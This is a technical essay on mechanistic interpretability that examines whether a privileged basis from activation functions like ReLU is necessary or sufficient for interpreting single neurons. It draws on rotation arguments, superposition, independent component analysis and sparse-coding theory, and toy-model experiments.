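# Whether a privileged basis is necessary or sufficient for interpreting individual neurons

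## The claim that only some network units can be interpreted one at a time

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers stand for. One established method is to study them one at a time. A researcher picks a number in one layer, feeds the network many inputs, and looks for what the inputs that raise that number have in common. Researchers found numbers in the image classifier InceptionV1 that rise when part of the image contains a curve at a particular angle.

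A common argument is that a single unit's value is worth interpreting only in layers where the network's architecture treats it differently from mixtures of the layer's values. Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis.

### Activation vectors, units and axes

For a given input, the numbers in one layer form an activation vector, and each coordinate is a unit. A layer with two units might hold the vector (3, 4), which can be drawn as an arrow running three steps along a horizontal axis and four along a vertical one. The set of axes is called the basis, and the standard basis is the one in which the computer stores the numbers. Other perpendicular axes describe the arrow just as well. If the first new axis points along the arrow and the second is a quarter turn anticlockwise from it, the same vector has coordinates (5, 0). This change of axes is a rotation, which preserves all lengths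 and angles. In general, an orthogonal matrix R performs the rotation by turning the vector h into Rh.

In some layers a rotation doesn't change what the network computes, because adjusting the neighbouring weights can cancel it. In other layers it does, usually because of an activation function. ReLU, a common one, replaces every negative coordinate with zero, so it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). In the rotated axes the same arrow has the coordinates (−1.4, −4.8), which ReLU would turn into (0, 0). Since the result depends on the axes, the axes along which the network applies the function differ from all other directions.

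The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains layers of both sorts. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each token separately. Every block computes a vector from the residual stream and adds it back to the stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after layer i as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where a(i) comes from attention and m(i) from the MLP.

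Inside the MLP block, one matrix expands the incoming vector, typically to four times the length of the residual stream, and an activation function then acts on each coordinate to produce the MLP activations. A second matrix shrinks these back to the length of the stream, giving the MLP output m(i). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) lists the MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and the MLP output and residual stream as having none. Coordinates of the MLP activations are therefore neurons in the strict sense, whereas those of the residual stream are only units.

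### Features and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually take a feature to correspond to a direction in activation space, which may or may not run along an axis. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", so the difference between "man" and "woman" behaves like a direction for gender. In this view, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present.

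*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adopts this picture and contains the best-known form of the argument about privileged bases. The authors concede that "feature" is hard to define. Their preferred working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. The definition also refers to neurons, which makes it awkward to use when asking whether features line up with neurons at all.

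A feature is basis-aligned when its direction lies along an axis, and a single unit then tracks it. A monosemantic neuron, such as a curve detector, responds to one feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

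One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer of two units can hold five features as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The arrows are not perpendicular, so each feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, they seldom occur together and the network can tolerate the noise. Large layers can store many features this way because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

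A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bereska and Gavves point out that features may be perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the axes. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would fit into a two-unit layer without superposition, yet both units would respond to both features. Noise during training, such as dropout (switching off random units), may also lead a network to spread one feature over several neurons so that the feature survives when some of them are disrupted.

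### The argument and its authors' qualifications

Elhage and colleagues (2022) begin their argument with word embeddings. If someone multiplies every embedding by a random invertible matrix and builds the inverse into the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, but all its coordinates have changed. There is thus no reason to expect any one coordinate to differ from any other direction. An activation function breaks that symmetry and may encourage features to align with the axes. Elhage and colleagues conclude that, when asking whether a neuron is interpretable, a privileged basis is "a minimal condition for the question to even make sense".

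They qualify this conclusion in the same passage, warning that features often fail to align with a basis even when it is privileged. They also note that researchers can study a layer without a privileged basis if they find interesting directions another way, such as by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". In the 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues had made an even weaker claim, that only "some types of interpretability" need a privileged basis, most obviously the inspection of single coordinates. They pointed to the large body of work on word embeddings that does not use one.

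Part of the conclusion follows from how the 2022 paper uses the word "neuron." The paper typically reserves it for a coordinate in a privileged basis, so no other basis could contain neurons. The claim is substantive only if it covers units in general, whether or not their basis is privileged.

The definition of privilege also changed. In 2021 it meant that some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with the axes. By 2022 it meant that the architecture makes the axes special, which *potentially* encourages alignment. The later definition is more useful because it leaves open whether features actually align. Neel Nanda makes the same distinction in his glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, explaining that a privileged basis need not be interpretable and that a space can have an interpretable basis without having a privileged one.

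Bereska and Gavves make a stronger claim in their 2024 review. They write that for a neuron "to be meaningful", the basis directions must differ functionally from other directions, whereas the 2022 paper had made a privileged basis a condition only for asking a question. They add that typical activation functions privilege the neurons' axes and so make it meaningful to analyse neurons individually. They do not claim that this analysis will succeed, since they say that features in a privileged basis can align with neurons but need not. They also use the word "neurons" inconsistently. In the caption to their diagram of the two kinds of basis, they state that calling coordinates "neurons" has no meaning in a non-privileged basis, but a few lines later they describe the "polysemantic neurons" of such a basis.

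Researchers still use this argument. Arora and colleagues, who trace which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour, chose to analyse MLP activations rather than MLP outputs. They hypothesise that the activations worked better because they have a privileged basis.

### Necessity, sufficiency and a stronger claim

This claim mixes two others. The necessity claim is that a single unit can be meaningfully interpreted only if its layer has a privileged basis. The sufficiency claim is that if a layer has a privileged basis, its single units can be interpreted.

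No one in this literature claims that a privileged basis is always sufficient for interpreting individual neurons, and one clearly polysemantic neuron in an MLP layer is enough to refute that claim. In the framework paper, Elhage and colleagues saw good theoretical reasons to be optimistic about MLP neurons, including the activation function, but found them much harder to form hypotheses about than they had hoped. The exception was neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. A weaker claim is that neurons in a privileged basis are, on the whole, easier to interpret than arbitrary directions in the same layer. This is still worth testing because researchers rely on it when they choose to start with neurons. Evidence that neurons are no easier to interpret than randomly chosen directions would count against it.

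Read literally, the necessity claim is false. If we rotate a word embedding so that its first axis lies along a gender direction, the first unit now has a plain meaning, even though the network computes what it did before and the layer still has no privileged basis. The argument can support a weaker claim, that without a privileged basis nobody has a reason, before looking, to expect a unit to mean more than a random direction does. Nanda takes this view in his glossary, where a basis counts as privileged only if one can predict it from the architecture alone. A basis inferred from the weights of one trained model may also be interpretable, but it could be completely different after retraining. Evidence against the weaker claim would be a layer without a privileged basis whose stored coordinates are reliably more interpretable than random directions across training runs.

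Both claims differ from the stronger claim that *nothing* in a layer can be interpreted without a privileged basis. A single meaningful direction in such a layer refutes the stronger claim, and the gender direction is an example. Elhage and colleagues rejected this claim in the same passage that gave the argument its usual form. It still deserves its own name, because evidence against it is easy to mistake for evidence against necessity. If a classifier can predict a noun's grammatical number from the residual stream, it has found a meaningful direction, but this does not show whether any single coordinate of the stream is meaningful.

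### What can make an axis special

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) lists possible sources of privilege besides the architecture discussed so far, including the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights during training), normalisation, regularisation, the initial weights and the structure of the output layer. To isolate the effect of the activation function, Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, using a set-up chosen to favour no axes of its own. The activation functions acted along directions that seldom coincided with the standard basis, the axes in which a computer stores a vector. No activation function came before the layer under study, so none could directly shape that layer's activations. After training, the activations still clustered around the activation function's directions and showed no alignment with the standard basis.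 This suggests that the standard basis does not attract activations by itself. However, Bird measured where activations cluster, and clustering along an axis suggests, but does not establish, that the axis represents a human concept.

Training can favour particular axes even when the architecture does not, and the residual stream is the main example. In real transformers, a few of its coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, whereas if the basis were arbitrary, a strong feature should spread thinly over all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used optimiser, but acknowledge that they have not proved it.

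Adam is a plausible cause because it rescales each weight's update by that weight's recent gradients. The gradient is the list of slopes the optimiser uses to choose its direction. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam takes steps of equal size along both axes. In the rotated axes from the earlier example, the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam steps only along the first axis, which is a different direction. Plain gradient descent moves in the same direction in either case. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) demonstrated the effect inside attention blocks. Singh trained transformers that began as exactly the same function and differed only by a rotation of their query and key weights, the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which. Under gradient descent, the copies stayed indistinguishable. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end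 of training the products of their query and key matrices were 56% apart in relative distance.

Adam's dependence on the axes does not by itself make any axis meaningful. If researchers found an interpretable coordinate in the residual stream and showed that Adam caused it, the necessity claim would fail as a claim about architecture. A looser version would survive, that something must single out an axis before its unit is worth examining. Nanda's glossary allows for this version by treating privilege as a spectrum, with Adam and floating-point rounding always making the standard basis slightly privileged.

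Whether each neuron encodes a single variable can also depend on the data. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) examines when this happens in networks whose units can never go negative and which minimise the total energy of activity and weights. To stay non-negative, a neuron needs an offset large enough to cover its lowest input, and the square of that offset adds to the energy. For example, if two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1, two separate neurons need offsets of 1 each, which add 1 + 1 = 2 to the energy. One neuron that sums the variables needs an offset of 2 if both ever reach their minimum at once, which adds 4, so separate neurons use less energy. If the data never contain that combination and the sum never falls below, say, −1.2, the mixed neuron adds only 1.44 and uses less energy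 than the separate neurons.

The range of the data therefore determines the outcome, and in one of their demonstrations removing a single data point turned a cleanly separated representation into a mixed one. The ban on negative values already made the axes special, because it applied to each unit separately. The data determined whether variables would line up with those axes. This is a direct counterexample to the unqualified claim that a privileged basis is sufficient, because the same architecture with the same privileged basis yields neurons that encode either one variable or a blend, depending on which examples the network must represent.

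## What the rotation argument proves and what it leaves open

The necessity claim rests on a short calculation. Suppose a layer has no activation function, and the rest of the network depends on its activation vector h only through a weight matrix W, so that the next layer receives Wh. We can build a second network by multiplying the matrix that computes h by a rotation R, so that the layer produces Rh, and replacing W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ (the transpose of R) is the rotation that undoes R. The next layer then receives WRᵀRh, which equals Wh. The two networks therefore have different weights and different activations in this layer, but the same output for every input.

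Unit i of the rotated layer is a weighted sum of the original units, with weights given by row i of R. That row can be any vector of length 1, so any direction in the original layer can become unit i of an equivalent network. Suppose unit 1 tracks whether a noun is plural and unit 2 tracks whether it names an animal. If we rotate these two axes by 45 degrees, both units respond to both properties. "Unit 1 tracks plurals" is then true of the original network but not the rotated one, although both compute the same function, so the statement describes the choice of axes rather than the function. Statements about directions don't have this problem, because directions rotate with the activations. If d is the plural direction in the original network, then Rd is the plural direction in the rotated one, and Rd·Rh equals d·h for any original activation vector h.

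Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, derive this for a network with two weight matrices and no activation function. They conclude that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature without changing the output.

In a transformer, many matrices read from the residual stream and write to it, and the argument works only if all of them rotate together, as Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021. Transformers also normalise the stream before each block, roughly by dividing the vector by its length and then rescaling each coordinate. The argument still holds, because rotation preserves length and the next weight matrix can absorb the rescaling, but it applies to fewer matrices. Any invertible matrix can replace R in a plain word embedding, but in a transformer, a matrix that stretches some directions more than others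 would change the lengths used in normalisation.

### Why ReLU blocks the rotation

ReLU sends (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

No matrix placed after the ReLU can undo this rotation, as a second vector shows. The same rotation turns (0, −2) into (1.41, −1.41), and ReLU then gives (1.41, 0), the same output as for (1, −1). The original layer mapped (1, −1) to (1, 0) and (0, −2) to (0, 0), but with the rotation their outputs are identical, so no later computation can recover the difference. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) states the general result that, for a randomly chosen rotation, the probability is 1 that no change to the next weight matrix can undo it on all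 inputs.

It can be proved that an invertible matrix applied before ReLU can be replaced by a matrix applied after it only if the original matrix reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU common in language models, also allows nothing beyond reordering and rescaling.

These leftover symmetries give "special axes" a precise meaning. If every permitted change must map a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, the set can contain only rays along the axes. Stretching one axis by different amounts tilts a ray between two axes into infinitely many directions, and the set would have to include them all. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this could potentially justify studying single neurons, but they don't present it as a proof that the neurons are interpretable.

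### A neuron as one term of a sum

What happens to a transformer's neurons when the residual stream rotates is easiest to see if we write the MLP neuron by neuron, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) does for a general hidden layer:

m(r) = Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·r + bⱼ) vⱼ

Neuron j has an input vector wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output vector vⱼ. Its activation is σ(wⱼ·r + bⱼ), where r is the vector in the residual stream and σ is the activation function. The MLP multiplies vⱼ by this activation and adds the result to the stream.

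Rotating the stream replaces r with Rr, wⱼ with Rwⱼ and vⱼ with Rvⱼ. Rotation preserves dot products, so Rwⱼ·Rr = wⱼ·r and the activation doesn't change. For instance, with r = (1, −1) and w = (2, 1), the dot product is 2 − 1 = 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, r is (1.41, 0) and w is (0.71, 2.12), and the dot product is still 1. The MLP's output becomes Rm(r), which is the original output rotated in the same way as the stream.

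A neuron's activation therefore doesn't depend on the basis chosen for the stream, but the entries of its output vector do. Rotating the stream can change whether neuron 12 raises coordinate 7, but not whether it makes the word *Paris* more likely, because the vector that converts the stream into a score for *Paris* rotates too.

Rotating the stream also leaves the connections between layers unchanged. Elhage and colleagues describe these connections with "virtual weights", which they compute by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one. The rotation cancels in this product. Rotation also preserves the angle between a neuron's own input and output vectors. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons whose two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these neurons may erase information from the stream. The two vectors would still be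 nearly opposite in any rotated copy of the model.

### From identical functions to equal expectations

The calculation proves that a rotated twin of the network exists, but not that training is as likely to produce the twin as the original. The weaker necessity claim requires the two to be equally likely. This claim says that without a privileged basis, nobody has a reason before looking to expect a unit to be more interpretable than a random direction.

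The rotation argument holds under two conditions. First, the initial weights must favour no direction, as when every weight is drawn independently from the same Gaussian. Second, the training rule must commute with rotation, meaning that rotating the initial weights rotates the final weights in the same way. Plain gradient descent meets this condition, even with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, because rotation leaves that sum unchanged. Under both conditions, every rotated copy of a trained network is as likely as the original. Looking at unit 1 of a randomly rotated copy is the same as looking at a random direction of the original, so over many training runs, unit 1 and a random direction must have the same average score on any measure of interpretability.

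The rotation argument cannot support a stronger conclusion than this, and even this one holds only to the extent that its conditions do. Adam violates the second condition, as Singh's experiment with rotated transformers showed. Godfrey and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis ignores any preference the training algorithm may have. The conclusion also concerns averages, so in a single run a unit could happen to lie close to a meaningful direction. This is unlikely in a large layer. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.03, where 1 would be perfect alignment.

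### How the data can single out a direction

A more important gap is that the argument concerns a symmetry of the function the network computes, and the activations need not share that symmetry. In any one network, the distribution of activations can differ considerably from one direction to another.

This example uses two independent hidden variables, which statisticians call sources. Each is 0 with probability 8/9, and 3 or −3 with probability 1/18 each. Each source has mean 0 and variance 1, so its kurtosis is the average of its fourth power, which is 81/9 = 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

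Suppose a two-unit layer without a privileged basis stores these sources after a rotation by 45 degrees. Each unit holds a blend such as (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The fourth power of the blend averages (9 + 6 + 9)/4 = 6, where the middle term comes from inputs on which both sources are non-zero, so the kurtosis at 45 degrees is halfway between the source's 9 and the Gaussian's 3. A researcher who knew nothing about the sources could measure the kurtosis in different directions, find that it peaks at 9 along two perpendicular lines, and so recover both source axes.

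A plot of the activations would show the same thing. Of the inputs on which at least one source is non-zero, 16 out of 17 have only one non-zero source, so they fall exactly on a source axis and together form a cross. Rotating the layer rotates the cross without changing its shape.

Methods that use only variances and correlations, such as principal component analysis, can't find the axes of the cross, because the two sources are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the same is true of their coordinates in any other perpendicular axes.

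Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves the general version for any number of independent sources with unit variance. The excess of kurtosis over 3 along a direction is the sum of the sources' own excesses, each multiplied by the fourth power of that source's weight in the direction. The excess is greatest in size when the direction coincides with the source whose excess is largest. Mixing shrinks it quickly, so that an equal blend of 100 sources like those above has kurtosis 3.06, barely distinguishable from a Gaussian's. High kurtosis therefore suggests that a direction depends mainly on a few sources, which makes kurtosis a natural statistic for comparing the stored coordinates of real transformers with random directions.

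The data single out two directions, but the cross can lie at any angle to the stored axes, and in this example both units are blends. The rotation argument still gives no reason to expect a unit to lie along either direction.

### When the directions are unique

Kurtosis is only one statistic, and a peak in it might be an accident of the example. Mathematicians have worked out when data of this kind determine their directions uniquely. One body of theory assumes that the sources are independent, and another assumes that they are sparse.

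Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the observed vector is x = As, where the entries of s are independent sources and the columns of A are the directions along which they appear. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) restates the classical theorem that, when A is invertible, the data determine its columns, apart from their order and scale, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

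The Gaussian exception is a limit of the data, because two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. The function has the same symmetry, so in this case neither the network nor its activations favour any direction. A non-Gaussian source, however, can have the same kurtosis as a Gaussian. Forré's example is a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and takes two opposite values with probability 1/6 each. Its kurtosis is exactly 3, so a search for high kurtosis would miss it, although the theorem still guarantees that the data determine its direction.

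Superposition requires a version with more sources than dimensions. Wang and Seigal note that if no source is Gaussian, the columns remain unique as long as no two lie along the same line. If one source may be Gaussian, they prove that typical columns in n dimensions are unique for up to n(n − 1)/2 sources, which is 499,500 sources in 1,000 dimensions. But with more sources than dimensions, ICA can recover only the directions. It generally can't determine how active each source was on a given input, because many combinations of sources add up to the same vector.

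Independence is also a demanding assumption for the features of a language model, since a feature for France and a feature for Paris will often occur together. Sparse coding instead assumes that each data point uses at most k of the m available directions. Hillar and Sommer proved a uniqueness theorem for this setting in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). Its main requirement, the spark condition, is that no two different combinations of at most k directions produce the same vector. Given enough varied samples, any method that then reconstructs the data exactly, using at most k directions per data point, must find the original directions, again apart from order and scale. Unlike ICA with too many sources, such a method also recovers how active each direction was.

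The five directions of the pentagon in the previous section satisfy the spark condition for k = 1, because no two lie along the same line. They fail it for k = 2, because a point in the plane can be a combination of two of the five directions in several ways. In general, the condition requires a layer with at least 2k dimensions, and Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every set of directions in such a layer satisfies it. They also extend the theorem to noisy data, where the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the noise, and to cases where the researcher has overestimated the number of directions.

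These guarantees are hard to use on a real network. Checking the spark condition for a given set of directions is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The theorems also require a very large number of samples. One of Hillar and Sommer's bounds requires k + 1 samples for every possible set of k directions, which is 646,800 samples for 100 directions and k = 3, and more than 10²⁴ for 1,000 directions and k = 10. These bounds are sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a similar guarantee for sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn such directions from activations, but it holds only with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error.

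The theorems show that, in principle, whether a layer has a privileged basis is a separate question from whether its activations determine particular directions, since the answer to one can be no while the answer to the other is yes. They can't establish that real activations are sums of sparse or independent sources, or that a direction determined in this way corresponds to a concept a person would recognise.

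### The objection from linear regions

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue that neurons and other directions may both be the wrong unit of description. A flat boundary divides each ReLU neuron's input space into a side where the neuron is on and a side where it is off. Together the neurons divide the space into many regions called polytopes. Within a region the set of active neurons is fixed, so the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant. Black and colleagues label each region with a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on.

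One objection to interpreting directions is that their meaning can change with magnitude. In a linear network, doubling an activation vector would double the output and leave the predicted class unchanged. In a ReLU network, the longer vector may cross a boundary and switch later neurons on or off. In one experiment, scaling up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar changed the classifier's prediction to cheetah. A direction may therefore have a stable meaning only within certain regions of activation space.

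"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" reports tests of this idea on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. Grouping nearby activations produced clusters that mostly had a single meaning, such as particular animals or strings of DNA. Grouping by the on–off labels alone also worked. In the image classifier, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and an untrained network showed no such difference. A third prediction had less support. If boundaries mark where a direction stops having the same meaning, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. But the boundaries were densest about halfway between an activation vector and the origin, and scaling vectors up changed the class where boundaries were sparse.

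Other results from Black and colleagues support using directions rather than regions. They extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 Small with a standard factorisation method. These directions were largely monosemantic across many regions, while the neurons' axes still looked highly polysemantic. Regions also have practical drawbacks. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 on–off patterns, and the number of regions grows exponentially as neurons are added. Smooth activation functions such as GELU blur the boundaries between regions. A list of regions also doesn't divide a network into parts that someone can understand separately, as features are meant to. Black and colleagues say they're "not sure" whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

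The objection is a good reason not to assume that a direction means the same thing at every magnitude. But the regions still depend on the privileged basis, because each boundary is where one neuron switches on. The objection also clarifies that the axes matter only because some inputs fall on the side of a boundary where a neuron is off. If two ReLU neurons were positive on every input the network received, ReLU would never change their values, and one could rotate the pair, adding a constant to keep both positive, without changing any output.

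Rotating the residual stream also preserves the regions, because every neuron's activation stays the same and so does its on–off label. A researcher can therefore describe the stream by regions, just as by directions, without relying on its stored coordinates.

### What follows for the two claims

The rotation argument supports the literal necessity claim only with the added premise that a unit's meaning must follow from the network's function alone. A word embedding rotated so that one coordinate lies along its gender direction is a counterexample to that premise. The rotated twin shows that a unit's meaning comes from the direction it lies along, not from its being a stored coordinate. The argument therefore supports the weaker necessity claim, provided that training favours no axes, but not the literal one. It also doesn't support the claim that nothing in such a layer can be interpreted,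 because the cross formed by sparse sources can be found in every rotated copy.

The rotation argument neither supports nor refutes the claim that a privileged basis is sufficient for interpreting individual neurons. It shows that a symmetry makes the stored axes arbitrary. ReLU breaks the symmetry, which removes that reason to expect the axes to be meaningless but doesn't give a reason to expect them to be meaningful. Suppose that x measures how much an image looks like a cat, y measures how much it looks like a car, and a network has to compute |x + y|. It can do this by adding the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(−x − y). Both neurons lie on privileged axes, and rotating the pair would break the computation, yet ReLU(x + y) responds to both cats and cars. The activation function determines which axes are privileged, but what each neuron responds to depends on the weights before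 it, which the rotation argument doesn't constrain.

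## Small networks whose true features are known

When a neuron in a real language model responds to a puzzling mix of inputs, it may combine several features or track a single one that people don't recognise. Nobody has a list of the true features to check against. In small networks trained on artificial data, the experimenter chooses the features and feeds them in as separate numbers, so the weights from the features to a neuron show which ones it responds to. The experimenter can test the sufficiency claim by training a network whose hidden layer has a privileged basis, then checking the weights to see whether each neuron responds to a single feature.

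### Storing features with and without a hidden ReLU

Elhage and colleagues built such networks for their 2022 paper. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is present with probability p, in which case its value is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and is otherwise zero. Features are dense when p is near 1 and sparse when p is small. The network has to pass all n features through a hidden layer of m units, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct them. Each feature i also has an importance Iᵢ, which determines how much errors on it count in the loss:

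L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one version of the network, the hidden layer is linear:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. This layer has no privileged basis, because replacing W with RW for any rotation R leaves WᵀW, and therefore the output, unchanged. A single entry of W therefore gives no information about the network's behaviour, so Elhage and colleagues inspected WᵀW, whose entries are the dot products between feature directions.

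The other version applies a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden layer now has a privileged basis, and each row of W lists how strongly the features drive one neuron.

The smallest case of superposition shows why it works better when features are sparse. Suppose a linear hidden layer has one unit and must store two features, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8, and the output ReLU turns (0.8, −0.8) into (0.8, 0), which matches the input. The network also reconstructs (0, 0.5) correctly. But (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3, and the output is (0.3, 0). The network makes errors only when both features are present. If each feature is present independently with probability p = 0.5, there is one such input for every two that contain a single feature. At p = 0.04, there is one for every 48, so the errors add little to the average loss.

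A hidden ReLU rules out this trick because the second feature pushes the neuron below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero. To store extra features, the network has to use combinations of neurons.

### Ten features in five neurons

Elhage and colleagues gave the version with a hidden ReLU five neurons and trained it on ten features. They set the importance of feature i to 0.75ⁱ, so the tenth feature matters about 8% as much as the first. Networks this small are hard to optimise, so they trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss.

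| Probability p that a feature is present | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | What the polysemantic neurons store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | nothing |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | three features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | five features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | eight features |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | ten features, each as a pair of neurons |

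When features are dense, each neuron responds to one feature and the network does not represent the other five. As features become sparser, the less important ones start to share neurons, and eventually all of them do. Where two neurons store three features, they use a kind of binary code: one feature activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and the third activates both. In the sparsest networks, each feature has its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron helps represent four features.

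Every row of the table has the same architecture and the same privileged basis, but not every row has monosemantic neurons, so a privileged basis can't be sufficient for them. The top row is still good evidence for the weaker claim that neurons in a privileged basis tend to be easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. On equally dense data, a network with a linear hidden layer also stores only the most important features, at right angles to one another. Nothing makes those directions line up with the units in the linear network, but they did line up when a ReLU was added.

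Keeping the best of 1,000 networks means the table describes good solutions rather than typical ones, although Elhage and colleagues say the two were often similar. They are more concerned that the network only has to reproduce its input, so the hidden ReLU never helps it and only restricts how it can encode features. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes every bias positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where ReLU changes nothing. Without a bias, a network with enough features imitates one by averaging over many features. As the previous section explained, one can rotate such neurons without changing any output, so the ReLU doesn't privilege their axes in practice.

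### Computing absolute values

To give the network a reason to use its ReLU, Elhage and colleagues had it compute the absolute value of each feature. Features now range from −1 to 1 when present, and the network has separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)
y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Given three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution, with one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values.

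The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute only 20 absolute values exactly. Importance was 0.8ⁱ, so the 21st feature mattered about 1% as much as the first. All neurons were monosemantic at p = 1 and p = 0.3. A few became slightly polysemantic at p = 0.1. At p = 0.03, a small number of highly polysemantic neurons handled features of low importance, and by p = 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate values of p, the layer contained both kinds of neuron, and those serving the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

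This is a stronger test of sufficiency than the storage experiment. The network needs its activation function for this task, so it can't avoid the privileged basis, yet sparse features still produce polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was, but the contrast between the two extremes doesn't depend on fine judgements. They also warn against comparing losses across sparsity levels to measure how much superposition helps, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

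A theoretical result connects sparsity to the kurtosis discussed in the previous section. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a simplified model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed in 2022. In that model, features with kurtosis below 3 get either a whole dimension or none, while features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3. A feature that is present with probability p, and uniformly distributed from −1 to 1 when present, has kurtosis 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. The effect has the same direction in the absolute-value networks, but the exact threshold doesn't carry over, since their neurons were still monosemantic at p = 0.3, where the kurtosis is 6.

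### Neurons with one strong feature and several weak ones

Many neurons in the absolute-value networks had a large weight from one primary feature and smaller weights from one or more secondary features. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its primary feature, but its weaker activations would be much more mixed.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from its primary feature and 0.2 from each of ten secondary features. Each feature is present on 1% of inputs, with values from 0 to 1. A secondary feature on its own can't raise the activation above 0.2, so almost every activation above that level involves the primary feature. A researcher who looked only at the 20 strongest activations would therefore call the neuron monosemantic, even though only secondary features are present on about nine in ten of the inputs that activate it.

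The toy network results therefore imply that neurons look more selective than they are when judged by their strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues note that earlier studies of language models found the same pattern.

A neuron's weights can also be misleading when read without the rest of the layer. In a pattern that Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition, a neuron might have input weights of 2 from feature A and −½ from feature B, and output weights of ½ to A and 2 to B. When B is −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5, which adds the correct value of 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. When A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. Another neuron cancels this error by pushing B's output below zero whenever A is positive, and the output ReLU then sets the negative value to zero. Someone who studied only the first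 neuron would wrongly conclude that A raises the network's output for B.

### Training and the loss also matter

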